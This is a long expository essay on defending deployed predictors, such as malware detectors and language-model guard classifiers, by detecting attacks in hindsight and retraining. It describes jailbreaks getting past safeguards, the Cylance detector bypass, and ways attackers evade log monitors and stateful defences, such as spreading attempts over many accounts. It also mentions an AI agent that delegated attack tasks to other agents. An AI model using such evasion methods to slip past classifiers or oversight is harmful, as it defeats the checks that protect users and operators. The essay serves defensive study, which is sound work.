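# Defending deployed AI predictors by detecting attacks afterwards and sending out updates

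## Background: predictors under attack and two ways to defend them

Adaptive defence is a way of protecting an AI system that people can deliberately fool. The operator accepts that some attacks will succeed, monitors the system in use, and replaces it with a corrected version after detecting an attack. Most research on such attacks has instead tried to train systems so thoroughly before release that attacks fail. No known method fully achieves this, which is the main reason to take adaptive defence seriously. Adaptive defence works only if someone notices the attacks and a few examples are enough to produce a fix. The fix must reach every copy of the system without doing more damage than the attack did. Attackers must not be able to outpace or corrupt the process, and the harm done in the meantime must be bearable.

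### Predictors and attacks on them

A predictor is a trained model that gives an answer or a decision for each input. For example, when a user downloads a program, the malware detector on their laptop examines the file and returns a verdict, malicious or harmless. BlackBerry (2019), the company behind the Cylance antivirus products, explains that a parser extracts measurable properties of the file (its features), and an algorithm then turns those features into a conclusion. All this has to happen fast. Microsoft says its Defender Antivirus runs a set of light models on the user's machine that return a verdict within milliseconds.

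A guard classifier does similar work for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It is a smaller model that checks users' messages or the large model's replies and blocks those it classes as harmful. Developers also train the large model to refuse harmful requests. But Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that this training is stored in the model's weights, where it is expensive to change, and that without a guard, nothing else stops a user who gets around it. A separate guard can be tiny by comparison, and its operator can retrain it without changing the large model.

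An attack is an input designed to make the predictor get it wrong. An attack on the malware detector is a harmful file that its author has altered so that it still works but scores as harmless. An attack on a language model is usually a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

Ordinary errors occur by accident, at a rate the operator can measure on test data, but an attacker searches for an error and can then repeat it for as long as the predictor stays the same, as Goodfellow (2019) pointed out in *A Research Agenda*. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of security. The Cylance malware detector had a repeatable error in July 2019. According to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber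 found a simple alteration that made the detector pass most known malware as harmless. An unskilled attacker could have made the alteration, which worked on about 85% of the malicious files the researchers tried, by their account, and on 50% in Cylance's own tests.

A missed attack can leave a laptop infected or, when the predictor is a guard classifier, allow a language model to help someone break into a computer network. But an operator can't simply block every doubtful input, because that produces false positives, which are harmless inputs that the predictor treats as attacks. When antivirus software raises a false alarm, for example, someone has to spend time and money finding out whether the infection is real.

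The right balance depends on the job. Email providers usually set spam filters to block only messages that are almost certainly spam, since losing a real email is worse than reading an advertisement. Anthropic chose stricter filtering for Fable 5, a language model it released in June 2026. It sets the model's guard classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). At launch, the classifier blocked almost every biology query, and a weaker model could end up answering people who asked about their lab results or symptoms. The company accepted this because it thought a single serious misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

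### Fixed and adaptive defences

A fixed defence is a predictor that stays the same after deployment, so all the protective work comes beforehand. The developer might, for example, generate attacks during training and teach the predictor to classify them correctly. One reason to keep the predictor fixed is that, as Goodfellow notes, training updates are unreliable and can often ruin a model, whereas a developer can test a fixed model rigorously once and then leave it running.

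Attackers adapt their methods. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting language-model agents, says that an attacker can revise the prompt after each failed attempt and gradually learn what the defence blocks, while the defence typically retains nothing from the attacks it has blocked or let through. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in robust models, writes that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

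An adaptive defence is a predictor that its operator changes after deployment in response to attacks observed in use. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the usual framing of the problem leaves this option out. Researchers tend to model defence as a game in which the defender trains a predictor, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error rate exceeds some limit. The game then ends, and the defender can only start again with a different method. A real operator whose predictor has just failed still has a running service and now knows something about the attack. Dai and colleagues want researchers to judge defences partly by how quickly they recover. Theorists have proved some results about what a changing predictor can gain from past attacks.

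The two approaches are compatible, and in practice operators need both. If half of the attacks on a predictor succeeded, its operator would have too many corrections to handle.

### The adaptive cycle and the exposure window

The cycle starts when an attack succeeds. The guard classifier passes a harmful request, or the malware detector passes a harmful file, just as it would a harmless one, so nothing visible happens. The operator learns of the attack only through detection in hindsight, which means finding out that an input was an attack after the predictor has acted on it. The operator then corrects the predictor, usually by retraining it on examples of the attack, tests and releases the new version, and resumes watching for attacks.

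Ming and colleagues describe one such cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guard classifier. Its security team learns of new jailbreaks from customers, the company's own exercises, or published papers and forums. The team confirms the problem and collects at least 30 examples, which software built on language models turns into about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. Without the harmless half, the classifier could learn to block the jailbreak's unusual style even in harmless requests. The software then retrains the classifier and checks the result, generating more data if the new version falls short and replacing the live version once it passes. A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the whole job. In its first two months as the main update process, the system handled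 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over.

The exposure window is the time from the first successful attack until the corrected predictor is in use. Every step of the cycle adds to it, though the fast steps may add little. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours cover only the work of adapting. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before anyone reports it, the window is about three weeks and a day, and halving the retraining time would hardly change it.

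The start of the window is also hard to date. In the Cylance case, the researchers went public on 18 July 2019, and CERT Coordination Center dates the patch to 21 July. The window was longer than those three days, because the researchers had a working attack before they published, and someone else may have found it earlier without disclosing it. CERT expected the patch to stop the specific attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the detector's remaining features almost certainly still allowed enough tampering for other attacks.

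How the window closes depends on where the predictor runs. A hosted predictor runs on the operator's servers, as most guard classifiers for commercial chatbots do. Once the operator has swapped the model on all its servers, every new request goes to the corrected version. An on-device predictor runs as a copy on each user's phone, computer or car. The operator has to send out an update and each device has to install it, so the window closes one device at a time and stays open on any device that is offline. An attacker who can buy the product can also search the on-device copy for weaknesses in private. Many products combine hosted and on-device predictors. Microsoft's antivirus checks a file on the machine first and sends unfamiliar files, or data about them, to larger models in the cloud. Cylance's product also had both parts. BlackBerry had corrected the scoring on its servers by 21 July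 and planned to send new software to customers' machines over the next few days.

### What adaptive defence is not

Filtering inputs as they arrive is part of a predictor's ordinary operation, but it is easily confused with adaptive defence because both involve detecting attacks. A guard classifier must classify an input almost immediately, and if it correctly blocks a jailbreak, there is nothing to repair. Detection in hindsight finds attacks that got through, too late to stop them, but it can use hours of computing, human judgement and evidence of what happened afterwards. Anthropic runs both kinds of check on Fable 5, with classifiers that act during a conversation and a separate analysis of patterns of misuse after the fact.

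Operators also retrain predictors when ordinary data changes, which engineers call drift. People write new software and pick up new slang, and a predictor trained on last year's inputs slowly gets worse. Nobody causes drift to fool the predictor, and it does not adapt to updates, so retraining on a schedule often handles it well enough. But drift and attacks can look alike to the operator. Part of Ming and colleagues' system searches live traffic for groups of conversations that lie far from anything in the training data, and a person then decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. An operator who mistakes drift for an attack trains the classifier to block harmless users, and one who mistakes an attack for drift may train it to let the attack through.

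Red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its developer's behalf, is closer to adaptive defence. Before release, it is part of preparing a fixed defence: testers find weaknesses and the developer repairs them while no user is exposed. After release, the distinction is less clear. Outside researchers revealed the Cylance weakness, and Anthropic's June 2026 update to Fable 5's guard classifier followed a report from researchers at Amazon. In both cases the operator changed a deployed predictor because an attack on it had worked, which is the adaptive cycle whoever the attacker was. Friendly attackers have the great advantage of telling the operator what they did.

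### Origins in antivirus software and spam filters

Antivirus companies worked this way before they used machine learning. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the early routine. A researcher received a new virus, looked for a sequence of bytes that was unique to it and present in every infection, and added this signature to the scanner. Virus writers responded with viruses whose visible code changed between copies. This left researchers with shorter signatures to match, which made false alarms more likely. For the most changeable viruses, companies had to write a separate detection program by hand, which could take days or months.

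In the mid-1990s several companies began to run suspect programs inside a simulated computer, which exposed the part of the virus that stayed constant. Nachenberg reports that this method let a researcher update a scanner in minutes or hours. Speed became a selling point. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* reports that when the Melissa virus appeared in March 1999, analysts at the antivirus company Symantec took six hours to produce a cure, while an automated system from IBM could do it in 40 minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to notice the virus or get the cure onto customers' machines.

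With spam filters, the same contest spread to predictors that learn from data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, traces the field's first studies to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes could get a spam message past a simple learned filter while keeping it readable. In 2005, spammers began to put their text inside images, where filters that read words could not find it. Filter makers responded by matching known spam images and extracting the text from suspicious ones. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and filter makers trained new predictors on visual features. Image spam declined after that, though spammers moved on to other tricks.

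Biggio and Roli use this history to separate reactive from proactive defence. In a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the system and builds an attack, then the designer studies the attack and builds a countermeasure. A proactive designer works out who might attack and how, simulates those attacks, and strengthens the system before deployment. Adaptive defence is reactive. The survey lists its main tools as timely detection of new attacks, frequent retraining, and having experts verify the predictor's decisions. It also recommends honeypots, which are online services deliberately left vulnerable by their owners to collect fresh samples.

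The survey favours proactive design because reaction cannot prevent an attack nobody has seen before. But it concedes that in some applications reacting may be more effective than preparing only for attacks that might come. Spam is a good candidate, since one missed message wastes a few seconds of its reader's time and the same trick soon turns up in thousands of other inboxes, where someone will report it.

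## Why a fixed predictor loses, and what learning from past attacks can guarantee

Goodfellow's case for changing predictors after deployment starts from the attacker's ability to make a predictor repeat a mistake. Researchers usually test a predictor on inputs drawn at random and independently of one another. Most research on attacks lets the attacker alter each test input but still draws the inputs at random and independently. A real attacker can choose the next input after seeing what happened to the last one.

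### The repeated-mistake attack

In the simplest version, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the predictor gets one wrong, then submits that input over and over. Suppose the predictor errs on a fraction r of ordinary inputs and the attacker can make m submissions. Finding the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. The remaining m − 1/r submissions all repeat it and all succeed, so the error rate under attack is about

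(m − 1/r) / m.

Goodfellow gives the example of an image classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary pictures (r = 0.02) and is attacked 10,000 times. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake. If the fiftieth try finds one and the attacker repeats that picture on the remaining 9,950 tries, the classifier gets 9,951 of the 10,000 pictures wrong, or 99.51%.

A more accurate classifier would hardly help. To keep errors to 5% over the same 10,000 submissions, r would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and Goodfellow thinks many tasks are too ambiguous for any classifier to reach that. Even then, errors would exceed 5% with more submissions, because the formula approaches 100% as m grows for any r above zero. Training on simulated attacks doesn't help either, since it usually leaves r on ordinary inputs unchanged or raises it slightly.

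The attack works only if the attacker can try repeatedly with little effort or risk. Someone wearing glasses patterned to fool a face-recognition gate risks arrest each time they fail, but someone uploading faked images from anonymous accounts risks very little and needs only one image that the site's detector passes as real. Attackers who want one particular wrong answer must search longer, because only some mistakes produce that answer. As a rough guide, Goodfellow divides r by the number of possible answers. For a malware detector, which has two answers, that only doubles the search.

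A fixed predictor can still be exploited if it draws each answer at random from a set of probabilities. An input that fools it once may fail the next time, so the attacker has to try inputs repeatedly and record how often each one works. But if the right answer for some input is not the most probable one, the predictor gets that input wrong at least half the time, and the attacker can settle on it. Fixed probabilities therefore can't bring the long-run error rate below about 50% unless the predictor has no such input.

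Letting the predictor abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure has a similar limit. The predictor will make fewer mistakes, so r falls, but the attacker needs only one of the mistakes that remain.

### A predictor that remembers its inputs

Goodfellow uses a deliberately crude method, the memorisation defence, to show that a changing predictor can do better than a fixed one. The predictor stores every input it receives and abstains whenever one is repeated. An attacker who resubmits an input that the predictor got wrong gets only abstentions, and one who keeps looking for new mistakes finds them at the ordinary rate. The expected error rate is therefore at most r, which in the example means 2% instead of 99.51%. A spam filter can mark a message as spam whenever it abstains, so abstaining often on an attacker's messages does no harm.

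The memorisation defence can mistake honest users for attackers, because honest users repeat inputs too. If a shop sends the same email to two customers and both customers' programs ask a server whether it is spam, the second query looks like an attack. Attackers can also make small changes to each copy, so the defence has to refuse near matches as well as exact ones. The predictor also never learns the right answer to the input it got wrong. Goodfellow suggests asking people to label suspicious inputs and limiting how many queries each user can make. The defence also fails against attackers with their own copy of the predictor, who can collect many different mistakes before they start. Goodfellow calls it impractical and offers it only as proof that some changing predictor can beat every fixed one.

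Engineers have since built defences that refuse near matches. One of them, Blacklight, has cut the success rate of some leading attacks on image classifiers to as little as zero. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out what such defences cost. In their simplest model, the system rounds off the features of each image and flags any image whose rounded features match those of an earlier one. Let f be the share of ordinary images that it flags by mistake, and q the probability that an attacker's small change is large enough to alter the rounding. The share of attack queries that the system catches is then at most

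1 − q(1 − f).

Reducing false positives lowers this ceiling. But when f is already small, q matters far more, and the attacker controls q by making larger changes. Experiments on Blacklight and a second system, PIHA, used up to a million images from each of two collections, and the results agreed with the theory. At every setting, catching more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary images.

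Theorists have begun to count unnecessary abstentions as errors. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) study a learner that may abstain while an attacker inserts inputs into an otherwise ordinary stream. Their error total includes every wrong answer and every abstention on an ordinary input, so a learner can't keep it low by abstaining on everything.

### From robustness to resilience

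The memorisation defence blocks a repeated mistake without correcting it. Dai and colleagues set a more demanding goal, which they call adversarial resilience. They assume that the attacker's repertoire only grows, since attackers do not forget what has worked. Suppose a new kind of attack joins the repertoire at time t′. A defence is resilient if it meets four conditions:

- On the kinds of attack that already existed, its error rate is at most δk.
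- On the enlarged repertoire, including the new attack, its error rate is at most δu, which may be higher than δk.
- Within a time Δt after t′, it produces a new predictor whose error rate on the enlarged repertoire is at most δk.
- On inputs that nobody has tampered with, its error rate never exceeds δc.

The operator chooses these values, and for a guard classifier might set δu to 40%, δk to 5%, δc to 1% and Δt to one day. When a new family of jailbreaks appears, the classifier is then allowed to miss up to 40% of those attacks at first, but no more than 5% a day later. Throughout that day, it must still handle at least 99% of ordinary requests correctly.

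Robustness, by comparison, sets one error limit for attacks and one for ordinary inputs, and allows no recovery time. Dai and colleagues describe it as resilience at a single moment. A classifier that misses 40% of new jailbreaks for one day would fail a 5% robustness test, yet it could still be resilient. However, a classifier that misses every new jailbreak is not resilient even if it recovers within minutes, because δu applies from the start. One reason to allow a higher initial error is that existing defences handle unfamiliar attacks badly. On a benchmark covering a wide range of them, the best defence classified only 3.3% of images correctly under the worst attack.

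The recovery time in this definition begins when the attacker acquires the new attack, so it includes any delay in noticing the attack. Dai and colleagues also propose an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the recovery time begins when the defender learns the general method for producing the attack, for instance from a published paper. The defender can then generate any number of examples and already knows the right answer to each.

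Neither version limits the number of successful attacks. At an error rate of 40% for a day, attackers succeed four times in ten attempts and 400,000 times in a million. If new kinds of attack appear more often than once every Δt, the predictor may never get back to the stricter limit.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for adaptive defence has six premises and concludes that an operator can keep the total harm from attacks tolerable even though attackers will sometimes fool the predictor.

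1. Someone notices successful attacks, soon enough for a correction to be useful.
2. A few examples of an attack are enough to correct the predictor, and the correction also covers close variations.
3. The corrected predictor reaches every copy in use.
4. The correction does less damage than the attack would have done, counting new false positives and anything else it breaks.
5. Attackers can't find new attacks faster than the operator corrects old ones, and can't corrupt the corrections.
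6. The harm done before each correction is bearable.

All six have to hold. Goodfellow likewise expected real defences to perform close to zero under attack until every necessary part was in place, and warned that adding one part alone might bring no measurable benefit.

The first three premises largely determine the exposure window. The fourth largely overlaps with δc in the definition of resilience. The sixth depends more on what the predictor protects than on the predictor itself. Theorists have proved versions of the argument's conclusion, but each proof assumes some of these premises.

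### A guarantee for defenders who only react

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, asked whether a company that only responds to attacks can do as well as one that plans ahead. They represent the company's computer systems as a network of states joined by steps. For example, an attacker who controls the web server is in one state, and a step may lead from there to a state where the attacker also controls the customer database. An attack is a path through the network. The attacker earns a reward for each state reached and pays a cost for each step, and that cost rises as the company spends more on defending the step. The same spending raises the attacker's cost less on steps that are harder to defend.

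In each round, the company divides a fixed budget among the steps. The attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the company then finds out which path it was. A proactive company knows the whole network beforehand and commits to one division for all rounds. A reactive company starts knowing nothing about the network and can spend money only on steps that attackers have already used.

The reactive company gives each step a weight, multiplies that weight whenever an attack uses the step, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose two steps are equally hard to defend and the multiplier is 2. After two attacks on the first and one on the second, the weights are 4 and 2, so the first step gets two-thirds of the budget. Another attack on the second step makes the shares equal. A very large multiplier would move almost the whole budget to the most recently attacked step,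 which is the overreaction critics of reactive security describe. The company avoids this by bringing the multiplier closer to 1 as attacks accumulate.

The main theorem compares the attacker's average profit against this rule with the profit that the same attacks would have made against any fixed division of the same budget. Over T attacks, the difference is at most

B√(log E / 2T) + B(log E + c) / T,

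where B is the budget, E is the number of steps in the network, and c is a constant that depends on how hard the steps are to defend. Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows. For a network of 100 steps with c equal to 1, the formula gives at most 21% of the budget per attack after 100 attacks, and about 5% after 1,000.

A second theorem shows that, over enough attacks, the attacker's return (total reward divided by total cost) is at most slightly higher against the reactive company than against the best fixed defence. If two of the 100 steps lead out of the starting point and both are as easy to defend as the model allows, the published condition requires about 6,200 attacks to guarantee a return within a factor of two of that benchmark, and about 190,000 to guarantee one within 10%. A large email provider may well face that many attacks, but a company with ten serious break-ins a year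 will not. The rule may do better in practice than its guarantee, though Barth and colleagues also prove that no reactive rule can improve much on it in the worst case.

Reacting to attacks can even beat planning ahead when the planner doesn't know what attackers want. If a company has twenty databases and only one contains anything worth stealing, a planner who can't tell which one has to spend a twentieth of the budget on each. A reactive company sees which database is attacked and moves its money there.

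The proof assumes several of the six premises: the company finds out about every attack, it can move money without penalty, and no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues say reactive methods are ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the company has no next round in which to apply what it learned.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker's cost rises in proportion to the defender's spending, which makes it harder to apply to predictors. Barth and colleagues consider this reasonable for a manager looking at hundreds of small repairs at once, but they note that a single patch would be more like a step, raising the cost all at once. Correcting a predictor is closer to applying a patch. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the general idea of learning from attacks than for any particular update process. Its benchmark is also modest, since the best fixed use of a small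 budget may be a poor defence.

### Counting the mistakes

Research on online learning, in which a learner updates after each answer, is closer to a predictor's situation because it counts mistakes directly. The simplest case, the halving algorithm, starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and answers each input by majority vote. It then learns the right answer and deletes every rule that voted wrongly. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are deleted. With 1,024 candidates, the algorithm can make at most 10 mistakes, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one rule. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the general limit, the logarithm of the number of candidates. This limit holds even if an attacker chooses every input and the order in which they arrive.

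Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, applied this reasoning to adaptive defence. They considered operators who detect attacks afterwards and either run the predictor in the cloud or push updates to devices. In each round of their model, an attacker who knows the current predictor alters an ordinary input. If the altered input fools the predictor, the learner sees it with the right answer and can update. The learner doesn't need to know in advance what alterations are possible. Montasser and colleagues prove that successful attacks can't outnumber the mistakes the learner would make on the worst possible sequence of inputs. The proof is very short, because whatever the attacker sends is one of the possible sequences.

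Most predictors come from an infinite set of rules, and for them the limit on mistakes is a quantity called the Littlestone dimension. It is defined by a game in which an opponent picks inputs one at a time and declares each of the learner's answers wrong, but must always leave at least one rule that fits everything declared so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of rounds the opponent can be sure of continuing.

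For some very simple kinds of predictor, an opponent can force infinitely many mistakes. Consider a filter that blocks every message scoring above a cut-off. If the learner has to find the right cut-off among n possibilities, the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and cause about log₂ n mistakes. If the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, the opponent can continue forever. Montasser and colleagues show that for cut-off rules, attackers can force a number of successes proportional to log₂ n even if the learner knows everything about ordinary inputs. For other kinds of predictor, their upper bound on the number of successes may be exponentially larger than their lower bound.

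Their paper also shows that a developer who fixes the predictor at release gets a narrower guarantee. The developer can run an attack program against a series of predictors and ship one that has survived enough attempts. That guarantee applies only to the attack program used, and a different attacker may do much better. The limit for a predictor that keeps learning applies to every attacker, including ones who change their methods.

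The guarantee assumes that at least one rule available to the learner withstands every attack, and that the learner is told the right answer after each successful attack. Nobody has shown that any guard classifier of practical size could resist all jailbreaks. Montasser and colleagues leave open the case where no perfect rule exists, and acknowledge that their more sophisticated methods may not be easy to implement.

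### How many mistakes attackers can force

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) approached the question from the attacker's side in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. They studied software that automatically writes signatures for malicious network traffic by comparing malicious samples with normal traffic. Each signature is a set of byte patterns, and the system flags any data that contains all of them.

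An attacker can confuse software that learns attack signatures by adding decoys, patterns that look just as likely to belong to the signature as the real ones. If the true signature has n patterns and the software can't distinguish each of them from r − 1 decoys, there are rⁿ possible signatures. Venkataraman and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log r mistakes, and any randomised learner to make at least half that many on average. This holds even if every sample is labelled correctly.

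If a signature has five patterns and r is 16, there are about a million possible signatures, and the attacker can force 20 mistakes, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of signatures. The halving algorithm would make at most 20 mistakes on the same list, so the limit is exact for deterministic learners.

The worst-case number of mistakes rises steeply if the operator refuses to accept one kind of mistake. A learner that may never raise a false alarm can be made to miss at least n(r − 1) attacks, which is 75 in the example. A learner that may never miss an attack can be made to raise at least rⁿ − 1 false alarms, or 1,048,575. The two numbers differ so much because malicious samples are far more informative than harmless ones. A malicious sample contains every real pattern, so the learner can rule out any pattern that is missing from it. A harmless sample shows only that at least one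 real pattern is absent.

A little tolerance makes a large difference. If t is the limit on missed attacks, the forced number of false positives is at least

r^(n/(t + 1)) − 1.

Raising t from 0 to 1 cuts the figure from more than a million to 1,023. An operator who can tolerate a few successful attacks may therefore spare ordinary users many false alarms, at least while the predictor is learning. If t instead limits false positives, the corresponding formula gives (n − t)(r − 1) missed attacks.

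Attackers have less room to mislead a learner when malicious traffic looks very different from normal traffic. If at most half of the signature's patterns ever appear together in normal traffic, Venkataraman and colleagues can prove that an attacker will force 4 mistakes, down from 20, on linear separators, a common family of learners. This is a lower limit, so the real number may be higher.

These results are compatible with the guarantee for reactive companies. Barth and colleagues average the attacker's profit over a long series of attacks, so a limited number of early losses has little effect on the average. Venkataraman and colleagues count the early losses. Their learner eventually stops making mistakes because every mistake provides information and the true signature never changes. If the attacker can switch to a new exploit with a different signature, the learner has to start again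 and may never stop making mistakes.

### The cost of delayed corrections

So far, we have assumed that the learner corrects itself before the next attack. With a real exposure window, an attacker can exploit the same mistake many times before the learner corrects it. Suppose up to 500 attacks succeed before each correction to the halving algorithm with its 1,024 candidate rules. These attacks may all exploit one mistake, and the algorithm would then learn no more from all 500 than from the first. It still needs at most ten corrections, but up to 5,000 attacks can succeed instead of 10.

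If an attacker succeeds 20 times an hour and the operator needs 25 hours for each correction, 500 attacks would succeed before each correction. Halving the delay would lower the limit on successful attacks by 2,500. Halving the list of candidate rules would lower it by only 500, because that saves just one correction.

Most published results on delay measure regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single strategy chosen in hindsight. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) compared the results available at the time and found that delay consistently multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the inputs, but only adds to it when the inputs arrive at random.

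The multiplication is easiest to see with a constant delay of τ rounds. A learner can cope by running τ + 1 copies of itself in rotation, so that each copy has received feedback on its last answer by the time its turn comes again. If one copy's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), the regret of all the copies together is at most

(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1)).

The halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes over any number of rounds. A delay of 499 rounds requires 500 copies, so the formula again gives a limit of 5,000 mistakes. Delay raises the limit less for the many other learners whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For them, a delay of 99 rounds multiplies the limit by 10.

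Delayed feedback does less harm when inputs are random, because those that arrive during the wait are a fair sample of the rest, and only some of them hit the predictor's mistake. Joulani and colleagues show that the extra regret is then roughly proportional to the largest number of answers awaiting feedback at any one time, and is incurred only once. An adversary can instead send the same successful input throughout every wait. A slow update process therefore harms an operator much less when the errors are accidental than when someone is exploiting them.

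Later work has improved the limits for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only how well its chosen answer did. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable regret against an adversary as roughly √(TK) + √D, for T rounds, K possible choices and a delay of D summed over all rounds. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, proved a limit with the same delay term for learners that choose from a continuous range, such as the settings of a model with k adjustable numbers. The table leaves out constant factors.

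| Problem | Limit on regret without delay | Limit with delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, full feedback, constant delay τ | f(n) | (τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1)) | Joulani and colleagues |
| Random inputs, at most G answers awaiting feedback | R | R + G | Joulani and colleagues |
| Adversary, bandit feedback, K choices | √(TK) | √(TK) + √D | *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* |
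| Adversary, bandit feedback, continuous choices | T^(3/4) × √k | T^(3/4) × √k + √D | Ryabchenko and colleagues |

In the last two rows, delay adds a separate term to regret. Against an adversary, this term still grows over time, since D rises with the number of rounds if every round has the same delay. With 10,000 rounds, 10 choices and a delay of 100 rounds in every round, √(TK) is about 316 and √D is 1,000, so most of the limit on regret comes from delay.

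An occasional slow correction, however, adds little to a limit based on total delay. Suppose feedback on one round out of 10,000 takes 5,000 rounds to arrive and the rest is immediate. The delay term in Ryabchenko and colleagues' limit is then about 71, compared with about 368 in the best earlier limit for the same problem. An attacker can take away much of this benefit by repeating an attack that nobody has noticed yet, because each repetition adds its own delay to the total. If nobody ever notices the attack, the predictor gets no feedback to learn from.

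## Noticing an attack after it has happened

A deployed predictor is not notified when an attack succeeds, so its operator has to discover the mistake some other way. Most guarantees about learning from past attacks assume that the predictor is notified.

### Why hindsight can see more

An operator who missed an attack as it arrived may still recognise it a day later. A live guard classifier has to be fast and cheap, but a check that runs overnight can use a much larger model and concentrate on doubtful cases. If a careful check costs one cent per exchange, running it on 10 million exchanges a day would cost $100,000, but running it on the 10,000 most suspicious would cost $100. People can then read the few cases that remain unclear.

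A later check can also look at many requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, for example when people probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. Some jailbreakers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works. Hundreds of these requests in an hour are hard to explain innocently, even though each looks merely odd by itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A check confined to one session would have covered only a small part of the operation.

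The strongest evidence often comes from outside the input. For example, a program that looked harmless starts encrypting its victim's files, or a cardholder disputes a payment that the bank's fraud detector approved. No model, however large, could have detected this evidence in the input, because it did not exist yet. But some attacks leave no such evidence. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot may do nothing with them for a year, and if they do act, investigators may never connect the harm to the chatbot.

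### Ten attacks among ten million exchanges

Reviewing stored logs is the method that operators control most directly. It is difficult mainly because successful attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are successful attacks, and an automated monitor catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each day the monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a thousand alarms is real.

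If a person needs ten minutes to judge each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 1,670 hours, which requires more than 200 people working eight-hour days. A second automated check makes the job manageable. Suppose a slower model re-examines every alarm and keeps 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Harmless exchanges remaining | Share that are attacks |
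|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10 | about 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second check | 8.1 | about 100 | 1 in 13 |

Reviewing the remaining alarms takes about 18 hours, which two or three people can manage. The second check causes the operator to miss about one more attack a day.

These figures depend on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If developers trained both on the same data, both may wrongly flag the same odd but harmless requests. If the second model kept 20% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain. The 90% catch rate is also optimistic, because every attack in the example has already got past the guard classifier, and a monitor built in a similar way may well miss it too.

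Grouping alarms by account can help even more than a second model. Suppose 100,000 accounts each have 100 exchanges a day, and the operator investigates only accounts with at least three alarms that day. If false alarms fall at random, only about 15 innocent accounts a day will reach three. An attacker who makes all ten attempts from one account will almost certainly reach three as well. However, false alarms do not fall at random, because some innocent users, such as a biologist or a security engineer, may set off the monitor all day. An attacker can also spread the ten attempts over ten accounts. Each account then gets at most one alarm, so the operator will not investigate any of them unless it can tell that they belong together.

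Reading logs at random is nearly useless against attacks this rare. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges a day would come across one of these attacks about once every 1,000 days.

The operator of an adaptive defence doesn't have to catch every use of an attack, because one confirmed example can start the correction. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each use of a new jailbreak, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the first 22. A weak monitor may therefore be enough against a popular attack, but it offers little protection against someone who needs to succeed only once.

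### Reports, traps and old files

Users are good at reporting attacks that are aimed at them. Someone who receives spam can recognize it, has a reason to report it, and can often do so with one click. In a successful jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has little reason to report it. Any victims are other people, who may know that someone has broken into their network but not that a language model helped. User reports therefore give the operator of a guard classifier much weaker evidence than they give an email provider. Attackers can also send false reports to mislead the operator.

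Outside researchers fill part of this gap, and their reports spare the operator from reconstructing an attack from logs. Many companies encourage them with bug bounties, which are payments for reported weaknesses, and Anthropic has a programme through which researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. But researchers choose what to investigate based on rewards, publicity or their own interests. Their reports show that an attack is possible and don't reveal whether criminals, who have good reason to keep a working attack secret, are already using it.

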